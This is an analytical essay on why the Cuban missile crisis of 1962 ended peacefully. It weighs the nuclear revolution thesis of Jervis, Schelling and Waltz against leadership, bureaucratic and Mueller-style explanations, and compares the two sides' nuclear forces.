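# The nuclear revolution thesis and restraint in the Cuban missile crisis

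## The crisis of October 1962 and the dispute over why it ended peacefully

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation in October 1962 between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles that the Soviet government had secretly shipped to Cuba. It lasted thirteen days, from the morning President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles to the day the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Kennedy later put the chance of disaster between one in three and even.

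Khrushchev withdrew the weapons, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Yet both had reasons to hold firm. Kennedy faced congressional elections in November and critics who thought he was timid about Cuba. Khrushchev badly needed a success because his farm reforms had failed and he had gained little from his long dispute with the West over Berlin.

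One explanation of why Kennedy and Khrushchev settled is the nuclear revolution thesis, the claim that mutual vulnerability to nuclear destruction makes victory impossible and nuclear-armed rivals therefore cautious. If the thesis is right, almost any two leaders in their positions would have looked for a way out. Early historians of the crisis instead credited Kennedy's talents, and many political scientists have sought an explanation in the inner workings of the two governments.

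### From the first shipments to the settlement

Khrushchev himself came up with the plan to put missiles in Cuba. Morgan (2023) dates it to May 1962 in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* and considers two motives the most important. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, where the United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. He also wanted to narrow the American lead in long-range weapons. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and missiles in Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads within range. The first missiles arrived in Cuba on 9 September, and by mid-October about 43,000 Soviet personnel were on the island.

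Kennedy, meanwhile, publicly warned on 4 September that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba, though he said he had no evidence of any (*Statement on Cuba*, reprinted by Teaching American History). He repeated the warning on 13 September, by which time the first missiles were ashore. The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that Kennedy was trying to calm Americans by affirming Moscow's assurances that it would send no such weapons, rather than trying to deter Moscow. The warnings committed him to a confrontation once those assurances turned out to be false.

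An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy was told on 16 October and assembled advisers who became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret offer to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a naval blockade. Kennedy at first leaned towards the air strike. But it would kill Soviet soldiers, and the general in charge of the Air Force's tactical aircraft confirmed on 21 October that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. A blockade gave Khrushchev time to reflect and still allowed Kennedy to order an air strike or invasion later.

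Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October, calling it a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war in international law. In the speech, he accused the Soviets of defying his warnings of 4 and 13 September (*Kennedy's radio and television address (excerpts)*). He wrote to Khrushchev the same day that his chief worry in their past dealings had been that Moscow would misjudge American "will and determination" (*Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*). By 25 October Soviet ships had turned round without testing the blockade, but Soviet crews went on preparing the missiles already in Cuba.

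On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long, personal letter, which the American embassy in Moscow cabled to Washington as the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He wrote that if the United States pledged not to invade Cuba, the Soviet military specialists there would no longer be necessary. He compared the two governments to people pulling on a knotted rope, who would eventually tighten the knot until nobody could untie it. A day later, in the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he also demanded that the Americans take their missiles out of Turkey. The same day, a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission and killed the pilot. Kennedy had said beforehand that he would respond to such an act by attacking the battery, but he decided against it.

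Kennedy's formal answer went out at 8:05 that evening. In the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), he answered the earlier of Khrushchev's two letters and insisted that work on the bases stop first. The reply included the no-invasion pledge but did not mention Turkey. His brother Robert, the attorney general, gave the Soviet ambassador a private assurance about Turkey. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, thanking Kennedy in the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* for his "sense of proportion". No treaty followed, and in a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an American official later described the arrangement as an implicit understanding "never formally buttoned down".

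### Structure, agency and vulnerability

In this debate, structure means the features of a situation, such as weapons, geography and incentives, that push anyone in a given role in the same direction. For example, Cuba lies 90 miles from the American coast, so any president would have had a large advantage there in ships, aircraft and troops, and any Soviet premier would have had to take that advantage into account.

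Agency is the part of an outcome that depends on the beliefs, skill or character of particular people. The missile plan is a good example. Khrushchev did not consult his intelligence analysts, and he went ahead after his foreign minister told him the deployment would cause a political explosion in the United States. Morgan quotes an assistant who recalled that Khrushchev tended to treat a favourite idea as "a sort of cure-all". Several aides urged him to announce a package of conventional arms and a defence pact instead, and a different premier might well have listened to them.

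A leader's choices are sometimes hard to separate from the constraints on him. Kennedy chose to issue the September warnings, but once he had, ignoring the missiles would have hurt any president. He recognized this on 16 October, when he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said we don't care."

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A missile submarine is the simplest example, because it could still retaliate after an enemy had destroyed every base on land, as long as the enemy had failed to find it. In an October 1961 statement that Slantchev quotes, Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, claimed that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the strike itself had done.

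Mutual vulnerability means that neither side can protect itself from unacceptable nuclear damage, whoever strikes first. Suppose one country could destroy nine-tenths of its rival's missiles on the ground, but the remaining missiles would still destroy two of its own largest cities. If its leaders consider that loss unacceptable, the country is vulnerable despite its advantage, and if the rival is also vulnerable, the vulnerability is mutual.

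Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is a more demanding condition because it requires each side to have a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the other. Two countries would meet it if each kept enough submarines at sea to level the other's cities after losing everything at home.

The difference between mutual assured destruction (MAD) and mutual vulnerability matters for 1962 because the arsenals were so unequal. According to the historian Bernstein in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons at the time and the Soviet Union had about 3,000. Someone could deny that MAD existed that October and still hold that both countries were vulnerable.

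### Three kinds of explanation

For about a quarter of a century, the standard account credited Kennedy's leadership. His aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, and later Robert Kennedy in his memoir *Thirteen Days*, described a president who forced Khrushchev to back down through toughness and careful planning. Bernstein calls this the "finest hour" interpretation and thinks that the declassified documents and the tapes of the ExComm meetings have demolished it. Kennedy had made a trade that his admirers concealed. Bernstein is also unimpressed by the discussions on the tapes, in which hardly anyone asked whether Khrushchev might be defending Cuba or trying to catch up in missiles, and nobody dwelt on the chance of a catastrophic mistake. According to Morgan, recent historians tend to see the crisis as a near-catastrophe and its peaceful end as luck.

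A more modest argument that leadership mattered still holds. Kennedy declined to bomb after the U-2 was shot down, and he kept returning to the idea of trading the missiles in Turkey when most of ExComm wanted to answer only Khrushchev's first letter. Perhaps another president with the same advisers and photographs would have gone to war. The more freedom one thinks the situation left Kennedy, the more plausible this is.

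The political scientist Graham Allison developed the best-known explanation based on the internal workings of government. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968) applied three models to the American decision to blockade Cuba. Allison published a book-length version, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

Analysts using the rational-policy model, now better known as the rational-actor model, treat a government as one person who lists the options, weighs their consequences and picks the best. They see the blockade as the sensible middle course, firm enough to show resolve and mild enough to leave the next move to Khrushchev.

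The organizational-process model treats state action as the output of organizations following their routines. Leaders can choose which routine to start and make small changes to it, but they cannot invent a new one in a week. The launch sites in Cuba fit this model. Soviet crews laid them out in the usual pattern and did not camouflage them. Slantchev suggests that the crews may have skipped camouflage because they had never needed to hide such sites at home and had no procedure for it. The familiar layout helped American analysts recognize the sites.

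In the bureaucratic-politics model, state action results from bargaining among officials with different posts, different goals and unequal power, and may be something that none of them would have chosen alone. Morgan explains the late discovery of the missiles in this way. Intelligence officials wanted U-2 flights over the middle of Cuba, while officials at the White House and the State Department feared losing another aircraft. From 10 September they settled for flights along the edge of the island, which found nothing during the five weeks when the missiles were arriving.

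The nuclear revolution thesis is a third explanation, in which the leaders' identities and their subordinates' quarrels matter little. Khrushchev set out its central reasoning in his letter of 26 October. He wrote that if the Soviet Union attacked, the United States would respond in kind, and added, "But you too will receive the same that you hurl against us." Only "lunatics or suicides" would start such an exchange. The letter is good evidence that he understood the argument but weaker evidence that it influenced him, because he had far fewer missiles than Kennedy and therefore a strong reason to insist that both sides would suffer equally.

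### Why Allison's case might count the other way

Allison chose the crisis because it should have suited the rational-actor model perfectly. A small group of men met in secret to make one decision with very high stakes. If routines and bargaining shaped even that decision, analysts could hardly ignore them when studying an arms budget or a trade dispute. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) credit his ideas with an "enormous impact" on research and teaching about foreign policy, but conclude that all three models need substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein denies that the 1999 edition, which Allison wrote with the historian Philip Zelikow, explains the crisis at all. Despite these criticisms, October 1962 is still the standard case against treating states as single actors driven by their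 situation.

The rational-actor model and structural explanation largely depend on each other. In its purest form, the model treats a government as a mechanism for getting from a strategic problem to its logical solution. Any government with the same aims would act the same way in the same situation, so an analyst who knows the aims and the problem needs to know nothing about the people involved. Allison himself used this reasoning to derive the basic proposition of deterrence, that a second-strike capability makes attack less attractive by making retaliation more likely and more damaging. Evidence that governments do not behave like a single reasoning person therefore weakens the case for predicting their behaviour from their circumstances.

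Allison was explaining the choice of a blockade, which is a different question from why the crisis ended without war. He confined his models to what governments decide and carry out, and set aside explanations that start from the international system. A defender of the nuclear revolution thesis can therefore accept nearly all of what he says about routines and bargaining. The two governments had little in common. Kennedy listened to his advisers argue for days, while Khrushchev, an impulsive man, had pushed through a scheme of his own. Yet both came to terms within a week of Kennedy's speech. If a shared danger led them to settle, the muddle inside each government supports the thesis, because the danger had its effect despite the muddle. The crisis would then be one of the better examples of structural explanation, though political scientists have taught it as a refutation.

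That reversal is tempting, but it needs more than the fact that nobody fired. Luck could have produced the same ending. So could a different structural cause. When Allison illustrated the rational-actor model, he had the analyst argue that American nuclear superiority would paralyse the Soviet side, in which case Khrushchev gave way because he was weaker, and shared danger had little to do with it. (Kennedy's own concessions are then harder to explain.)

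So the thesis has to pass three tests. The first is whether the United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable in October 1962, when the United States had nine times as many nuclear weapons. The second is whether mutual vulnerability led Kennedy and Khrushchev to settle, or whether they did so for reasons that would have applied without nuclear weapons. The third is what else it caused, because both countries had nuclear forces ready for use that month, and some of those forces came close to starting a war that neither leader had ordered.

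## How mutual vulnerability is supposed to produce restraint

American strategists developed the nuclear revolution thesis over about four decades. Bernard Brodie stated the basic idea in *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He wrote that the chief purpose of the American military had until then been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". Around 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling worked out how two countries could still bargain with weapons that would be disastrous for either to fire. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who explained state behaviour by the distribution of power, later argued that nuclear weapons make any country that has them more careful.

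Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, brought this work together in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In his theory, all-out war is unwinnable only when both sides have a second-strike capability. Thirty years later, Gavin introduced a set of essays on the book in *Book Review Roundtable*. Some of the critics the essayists discuss think this stalemate is harder to secure than Jervis supposed.

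### Scale, shared loss and speed

Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), identified three properties of nuclear war that together change how leaders behave. The destruction would be enormous, both sides would suffer it, and it could happen within days or hours.

He thought the worldwide effects of a nuclear war would be about ten times greater than those of any earlier war, though he did not claim that it would exterminate humanity. He doubted that the societies involved could ever rebuild. He also thought that a leader willing to risk half the population might still hesitate to destroy everything his country had treasured throughout its history.

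Shared loss matters because it removes the possibility of winning. Jervis distinguished two senses of winning. A country can come out of a war better off than it went in, or better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France won the Second World War only in the second sense, since defeat by the Nazis would have been far worse. An all-out nuclear war would leave both sides worse off than almost any concession would.

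Some American officials instead asked which side would be less badly damaged. Harold Brown, as secretary of the Air Force, worried in 1968 that the Soviets might not be deterred if they expected to recover three or four times faster than the United States. Jervis called this way of thinking "remarkably apolitical" because it leaves out what the war was for. A country that recovered first might still regret having fought.

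The speed of a nuclear war matters because governments could not count on having time to change their minds. A conventional war has to go on for a long time to do enormous damage, so either government can offer terms once the losses begin to look intolerable. Governments tried this in both world wars and failed, but they could always try again.

Conventional weapons can produce some of these effects, but Jervis argued that they do not produce all of them together. The Second World War was very destructive, yet the Allied countries survived as victors, and most people in the defeated countries lived through it and many later prospered. Conventional wars can also be quick, but Germany's quick campaigns in 1939–40 and Israel's in 1967 ended in victory for one side. A leader who has only conventional weapons to fear can therefore hope to win with few losses, or at least to stop fighting before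 the losses become too great.

Jervis acknowledged an exception. It can be rational for leaders to start a war they expect to lose if the likely result of not fighting is even worse. Nuclear danger should therefore restrain leaders most when the alternative to war is tolerable, and the terms offered in a crisis matter as much as the weapons.

### Fear of retaliation and fear of losing control

A leader might hold back because he fears that his rival will deliberately retaliate, or because he fears that the crisis will turn into a war that neither of them has chosen. Writers on nuclear deterrence often do not distinguish between these two reasons.

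A threat of deliberate retaliation is most believable as a response to an all-out attack. It is much less believable that a president would destroy Soviet cities, and so lose American ones, because Soviet troops had stopped a convoy on the road to Berlin. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, concluded in 1983 that the sole purpose of strategic nuclear forces was to deter the other side from using its own. If he was right, nuclear weapons do little to prevent smaller conflicts and may encourage them. Glenn Snyder, another strategist, used the term "stability-instability paradox" for the idea that starting a conventional war looks safer when it is less likely to turn nuclear.

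Fear of losing control does not depend on anyone's willingness to commit suicide. A leader can be certain that his rival wants peace and still worry about a panicked officer, a false alarm or a misunderstood order. Jervis thought such fears dominated the bargaining in October 1962. He quoted Arthur Schlesinger's judgement that Kennedy was afraid "not of Khrushchev's intention, but of human error", and cited Kennedy's exasperated remark on hearing that a U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union.

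The two fears should lead to different behaviour. A leader who fears only deliberate retaliation can safely push right up to the point at which his rival would strike, if he knows where it is, but one who fears losing control has no safe limit because even a small step adds some risk. Charles Glaser, a political scientist writing in Gavin's roundtable, credits Jervis with using this point to weaken the stability-instability paradox, which holds fully only if there is no chance of nuclear escalation. There is always some chance. But Glaser thinks Jervis took the argument slightly too far when he concluded that conventional strength hardly matters between countries that can destroy each other.

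Jervis also had some evidence from past crises. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied failures of deterrence, found that countries that challenged a rival almost always believed they could calculate and control the risks. This suggests that a leader who doubted his control would be less likely to start a confrontation. The finding also shows the limits of the mechanism, since leaders had repeatedly convinced themselves that they were in control.

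### The threat that leaves something to chance

In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained how a country can use the fear of losing control as leverage against a rival.

One of his examples involves two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe him, because the speaker would drown too. But if he rocks the boat so that it may tip over, the other has a good reason to start rowing. The man rocking the boat only has to create a real chance that they will both drown, without ever deciding to drown anyone.

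A rival is also unlikely to believe a government that threatens all-out nuclear war over a limited dispute. The government can instead do something that makes such a war slightly more likely, such as blockading a port, sending troops into a disputed area or introducing a new weapon into a small war. The rival then has to consider that war might break out even if both governments are careful.

Schelling imagined an ideal device for this purpose, a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, each time with a known chance that the box will start a total war. The owner shows the Russians that he cannot switch it off and that it will run until they meet his demands. He does not need to persuade them that he would choose war, because chance determines whether the box starts one.

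The daily chance has to be small. An ordinary threat does no harm if the other side complies, so it can safely be larger than necessary. The box, however, is dangerous from the moment it starts, and if the chance were high, the box might destroy both countries before the Russians had time to comply. Schelling compared a 1 per cent weekly risk of enormous disaster with a steady weekly loss worth 1 per cent of that disaster. A country can bear such a loss for a while, but it has a strong reason to end it.

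Schelling thought governments' ordinary ways of making decisions were unreliable enough to leave the outcome of a crisis partly to chance. Officials act on incomplete evidence and may respond to a false alarm. Two governments may commit themselves to incompatible positions. A hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, or fall to a subordinate who would not choose as the president would. For Schelling, this unreliability was why even a careful rival should be afraid. Allison later used similar features of government to challenge the view of the state as a single rational actor.

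This led Schelling to redefine brinkmanship. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people usually imagine, where someone can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Anyone who steps onto the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the rival roped to him, and nobody can tell exactly how much more dangerous the next step will be.

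When a crisis could slide into nuclear war, a leader has reason to keep pressing because his rival also fears war and may give way first. But he faces the same danger, so he has reason to stop when another step would add more risk than it is worth. Neither leader needs to be kind or unusually wise to behave this way.

Using shared risk to make a rival undo something is harder than using it to stop him from doing it. A driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to cause a collision, but a driver who wants to move a car already in the way has to threaten the collision himself. Schelling called threats of this second kind "compellent", and Kennedy needed one in October 1962 because the missiles were already in Cuba. Such threats often mean starting something dangerous and continuing until the other side complies. If the side that started it can also call it off,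 its rival may wait, and the dispute becomes a war of nerves.

According to Gavin, Kennedy had studied a version of this argument in July 1961, about fifteen months before the crisis, in a memo Schelling wrote for him on the Berlin dispute. Schelling advised that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use them to raise the risk for the Soviets, and that destroying the target was incidental. He called for planning "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president.

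Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the beginning of a general war and launched everything they had before it could be destroyed. Schelling's theory therefore explains why leaders would be cautious, but a confident reader could also take it as advice to run risks.

### How much risk is worth running

An invented example shows how the size of the disaster affects a leader's choice. Suppose a leader in a crisis can either settle now, gaining and losing nothing, or hold out for more. If he holds out, there is a chance *p* of a war in which he loses *C*. If there is no war, there is a chance *q* that his rival gives way and he gains *G*. If the rival doesn't give way, the leader gains and loses nothing.

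Holding out is worthwhile only if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1 − p)qG > pC

Rearranging this gives the highest risk of war he should accept:

p < qG / (qG + C)

Let *G* be 1 and *q* be 0.5, so that he has an even chance of getting what he wants if there is no war. If his loss from war would be 10, he should hold out as long as the risk of war is below about 5 per cent. If his loss would be 1,000, with the same prize and odds of success, the limit falls to about 0.05 per cent, or one chance in two thousand. He should therefore refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of the larger war even if he would accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of the smaller one.

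The same numbers can be used to show why he might press harder before he stops. Suppose war is worth −1,000 to him and the risk of it is currently 0.01 per cent. Holding out is then worth about 0.40. A blockade would raise his chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and the risk of war to 0.03 per cent. Holding out would then be worth about 0.50, so he should order the blockade. An air strike might raise his chance of success to 0.9 but the risk of war to 0.1 per cent. Holding out would then be worth about −0.10, and he would do better to settle.

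The example so far leaves out any loss from settling, but in politics there usually is one. If a leader would lose 5 in humiliation and influence by settling, and still lose nothing by holding out without success, the highest acceptable risk rises from about 0.05 to about 0.55 per cent. Each leader therefore has an interest in making it easier for the other to give way, even when he has the upper hand. He can do this with a promise not to invade, or a secret concession on a third country's missiles.

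This restraint depends on what the leader believes about the risk of war. If he is convinced that there is none, *p* is zero and he would not hold back even if war would do infinite harm. The leaders in George and Smoke's cases made a less extreme version of this mistake. In a real crisis, nobody knows whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in twenty, so two sensible leaders might choose differently.

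### What Jervis's theory predicts

Gavin's roundtable reproduces Jervis's list of what should happen if the nuclear revolution was real. Some of the predictions are about how leaders behave during a crisis, and others are about the years between crises.

| Prediction | Does it concern behaviour inside a crisis? |
|---|---|
| The superpowers remain at peace | Partly, because a crisis is when peace is most likely to break down |
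| Crises are rare | No |
| Neither side is eager to press its bargaining advantages to the limit | Yes |
| The status quo is relatively easy to maintain | Partly, when one side provokes a crisis by trying to change it |
| Political outcomes do not closely follow the nuclear or conventional balance | Yes, when it comes to who concedes what |

The last prediction follows from Schelling's slope. A country with fewer weapons can still raise the risk of a disaster that both countries would suffer. Extra warheads therefore help little in bargaining once each side can destroy the other.

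The Cuban missile crisis is most useful for testing the predictions about pressing advantages and about the military balance. A single crisis cannot show whether crises are rare. Jervis said in 1988 that there had been no severe crisis for more than a quarter of a century, unless one strained to count the 1973 Middle East war. He also cited Cuba as an example of moderation, since Kennedy had been unwilling to push the Soviets as hard as he could. That fits the prediction, but Jervis already knew how the crisis had ended when he formulated the theory.

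The predictions about peacetime have been less accurate. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that governments that accepted the theory would have kept small retaliatory arsenals and modest conventional forces. Instead, the superpowers built huge arsenals, and American leaders repeatedly pursued missile defence and nuclear superiority. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, seemed to be adopting deliberate escalation as a strategy in their crisis of February 2019. Jervis blamed such behaviour on "conventionalization", his term for applying pre-nuclear ideas to nuclear weapons.

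Jervis's explanation is plausible, but it implies that mutual vulnerability does not automatically make leaders behave sensibly, since they can misunderstand their own situation for decades. Tannenwald thinks the theory describes military planning badly but crises much better, noting that leaders who faced the prospect of nuclear war during the Cold War stepped back from it. Jervis seems to have had doubts as well. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin remembers a lecture in which Jervis spent almost an hour arguing against his own book.

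### Mueller's case that the weapons were irrelevant

The political scientist John Mueller accepted that the superpowers had been cautious but denied that nuclear weapons were the reason. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the postwar world might have turned out much the same without them.

He gave four other explanations. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and nobody who remembered it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union had won that war and were broadly content with what they held. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over attacks on major powers. Both governments also believed that a small conflict could easily grow into an intolerable one.

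Mueller also thought American industry was a powerful deterrent. During the Second World War, the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots, among much else. Stalin knew that even if he could overrun Western Europe, he could not stop the Americans from mobilizing and wearing him down.

The Korean War was one of Mueller's main examples. In 1950 Stalin at least acquiesced in an attack on South Korea although the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons, and Mueller concluded that the war would have happened in much the same way without them. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of the bomb keeps everyone at peace, but weaker evidence against Jervis, whose theory applies only when both sides can retaliate.

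Mueller applied the same reasoning to crises. He admitted that nobody could rerun the postwar decades without nuclear weapons, but he could not see why leaders would have been much more casual about escalation if they had only another world war to fear. He wrote that jumping from the 50th floor is probably more frightening to think about than jumping from the 5th, but people who enjoy life even a little will do neither. On Cuba, he noted that Khrushchev seemed as affected by his memories of the two world wars as by the prospect of nuclear destruction.

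Jervis replied that this understated the difference between the two kinds of war. The Second World War destroyed the regimes that started it, but their populations mostly survived and the Allies were not destroyed. In a war without nuclear weapons, one side can at least hope to gain. He also doubted that another conventional war would have to be long. Many American officials believed for years that the Soviets could win quickly and with few losses in Europe. If they had, the United States might have made peace rather than fight the Second World War again, and the horror of that war, which Mueller himself had stressed, would have been a reason to do so.

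Jervis nevertheless agreed with much of Mueller's argument. Mueller distinguished crisis stability, in which neither side can gain by striking first, from general stability, in which both sides prefer peace for much broader reasons. For example, the United States could attack Canada with little fear of punishment, but there is no danger that it will. Jervis accepted that modern countries have less to gain from war than they once did. But he added that even countries content with the status quo can end up fighting, because one may be unable to make itself safer without making another less safe.

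In the invented example, the highest acceptable risk depends on the ratio of *C*, the losses from war, to *G*, the gain. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons had made the losses enormous. Mueller argued that the superpowers had so little to gain that even the losses from a conventional war were enough to restrain them. If the gain falls from 1 to 0.01, a loss of 10 restrains a leader as much as a loss of 1,000 did before. Both men could explain a long peace between contented countries.

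Their explanations differ when one side is not content. Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons might help if a reckless leader took power or an unprecedented crisis broke out over something vital to both sides, but he regarded this as insurance against disasters that had never been likely. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because he was dissatisfied with the military balance and feared for an ally, so contentment explains less about October 1962 than about the quiet years that followed. To explain the crisis, Mueller has to rely mainly on the fear that a fight in the Caribbean would spread. Without nuclear weapons, an American invasion of Cuba would have looked rather like the quick local victory that Jervis thinks conventional deterrence sometimes fails to prevent.

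### Waltz's change of emphasis

Waltz originally attributed the long peace to something else. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that a system dominated by two great powers is itself stable. The United States and the Soviet Union could each match the other with its own resources, so neither depended on allies who might desert it. A gain or loss elsewhere was unlikely to upset the balance between them.

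Waltz denied that nuclear weapons had made the United States and the Soviet Union the two dominant powers. In a passage that Mueller quotes, he wrote that even if nobody had split the atom, the two countries would far surpass all others in military strength and each would remain the greatest threat to the other. Their dominance is also a structural explanation for restraint. If Kennedy and Khrushchev held back because they led the only two superpowers, structure mattered in October 1962 but the nuclear revolution thesis would still be wrong.

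Jervis observed that Waltz later put more weight on the weapons. Waltz (1981) subtitled his essay *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* "More May Be Better". In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace" and argued that they offer security at a reasonable cost. He extended this claim to small countries, so the existence of two superpowers could not support it. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, he thought that even Iraq would be more cautious with nuclear weapons than without them.

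Waltz and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, debated this claim in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz held that nuclear weapons make war less likely by making it more destructive, while Sagan argued that their spread would make the world less stable. Jervis also thought Waltz had gone too far. Strongly dissatisfied countries might take risks that the superpowers had avoided, because people who find their situation intolerable tend to persuade themselves that they can change it.

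Jervis and Waltz also disagreed about how much leaders' perceptions matter. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in a tribute published with Gavin's, contrast Waltz's attention to the conditions states face with Jervis's attention to how leaders perceive those conditions. They recall Jervis's remark that the military balance could hardly explain why Soviet leaders suddenly changed their estimate of the risks the United States would run in October 1962. For Jervis, mutual vulnerability restrains leaders once they recognize it, which some do late.

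Waltz's two explanations also differ on when the superpowers should have become cautious. There were only two superpowers in the late 1940s and 1950s, so if their number explains their caution, they should have been about as careful in the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 as they were over Cuba. They should have become more careful as the Soviet Union acquired the means to destroy American cities if vulnerability is the explanation. Comparing the two crises cannot settle the question alone, because the leaders and the stakes had also changed. What Kennedy and Khrushchev said and did as the danger grew is more direct evidence.

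## Whether the superpowers were mutually vulnerable in October 1962

The nuclear revolution thesis applies only to rivals that are both vulnerable, so it can explain the settlement only if each country faced unacceptable nuclear damage in October 1962. The Soviet Union clearly did. It is less clear whether the United States did, because it had far more weapons and might have destroyed most of the Soviet ones before the Soviets could fire them.

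### What each country could fire at the other

Total stockpiles are a poor guide to mutual vulnerability because most of the weapons could not reach the other country. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012), a detailed count of both sides' nuclear forces, put the American stockpile at about 26,400 weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,300. The United States kept roughly 4,375 weapons in Europe, for example, mostly artillery shells, land mines and other battlefield weapons. The Soviet Union had more than 550 missiles that could hit Europe or American bases in Asia but could not cross an ocean.

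The American lead was even larger in weapons that could reach the other side's homeland. The Soviet figures below exclude the missiles in Cuba.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total stockpile | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
| Weapons able to reach the other homeland | about 3,500 | 300 to 320 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 182 at the peak, on 3 November | 42 |
| Strategic bombers | 1,479 at the peak, on 4 November | about 160 |
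| Submarine ballistic missiles within range | 112 | none |

Norris extrapolated the figure of 3,500 from older war-planning documents, so it is less certain than his counts of missiles. The number of American weapons ready to use also varied from day to day. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, had 1,422 ready on 19 October and more than twice as many by 4 November.

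Some American weapons would have been very hard for a Soviet attack to destroy. Seven submarines carried 112 missiles, and after the alert began, 66 B-52 bombers took off each day with nuclear bombs on board, so that some were always in the air.

The Soviet force was much weaker than its small size alone would indicate. Six of the 42 intercontinental missiles were an early type that took twenty hours to prepare and could not stay ready for more than a day. Another ten stood on open launch pads and normally took three hours to prepare. Only the 26 in underground silos could be launched within about fifteen minutes. Soviet missile submarines had to come within a few hundred miles of their targets to fire, and none played a part in the crisis.

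Nearly all the other Soviet weapons were bombs, about 270 of them. The aircraft carrying them would have had to get past American and Canadian fighters, many armed with nuclear missiles. Norris thinks these defences would probably have stopped every bomber. That may be too confident, since no air force had ever fought such a battle, and a single bomber that got through could have destroyed a city.

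Missiles in Cuba were a way round these problems. Khrushchev planned to send 80, but only 36 medium-range missiles arrived, with one-megaton warheads and 24 launchers. These missiles had a range of about 1,300 miles, enough to reach Washington, Houston or Cincinnati. The longer-range missiles never arrived, although 24 warheads for them did. According to the Soviet general in charge of the missile troops, only six to eight missiles were operational when the order to dismantle them came on 28 October.

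The Soviets also had 98 smaller warheads on the island or in port there, for cruise missiles, short-range rockets and light bombers. They added little to the threat to American cities. They were meant mainly for use against an invasion, and American officials did not know about most of them when they discussed invading.

### How much damage is enough

People who disagree about whether the United States was vulnerable often have different amounts of damage in mind. Some would require the assured destruction of a whole society, while others would set the threshold at the loss of a few cities. A cautious leader might hold back just because he could not be sure that a first strike would work.

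The Soviet Union faced assured destruction no matter who struck first. Even if its forces had somehow destroyed every American base, American submarines at sea could still have destroyed dozens of Soviet cities. An all-out American attack would have been far worse, with a combined yield that Norris estimates at 6,300 megatons.

The United States did not face assured destruction if it struck first. Most of the Soviet weapons that could reach it were on aircraft, and American planners planned to attack Soviet military bases and missile sites immediately. A Soviet surprise attack might have come closer to destroying American society, but only if a large share of the bombers had reached their targets.

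The Soviet Union could have hit a few American cities. One Soviet missile in a silo, or one of the few operational missiles in Cuba, could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. An American strike on Cuba alone would have left the forces in the Soviet Union untouched. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a Pentagon-published study of preventive attacks on nuclear forces, treats retaliation from the Soviet homeland as a greater danger than retaliation by any missiles that survived in Cuba.

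American leaders also had good reason to doubt that a first strike would work, because they did not know exactly what they would have to destroy. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had 60 to 65 operational intercontinental missiles, about 50 percent more than it had, which made an attack look more dangerous than it was. But McNamara underestimated the danger, because he did not believe that the nuclear warheads for Cuba had arrived.

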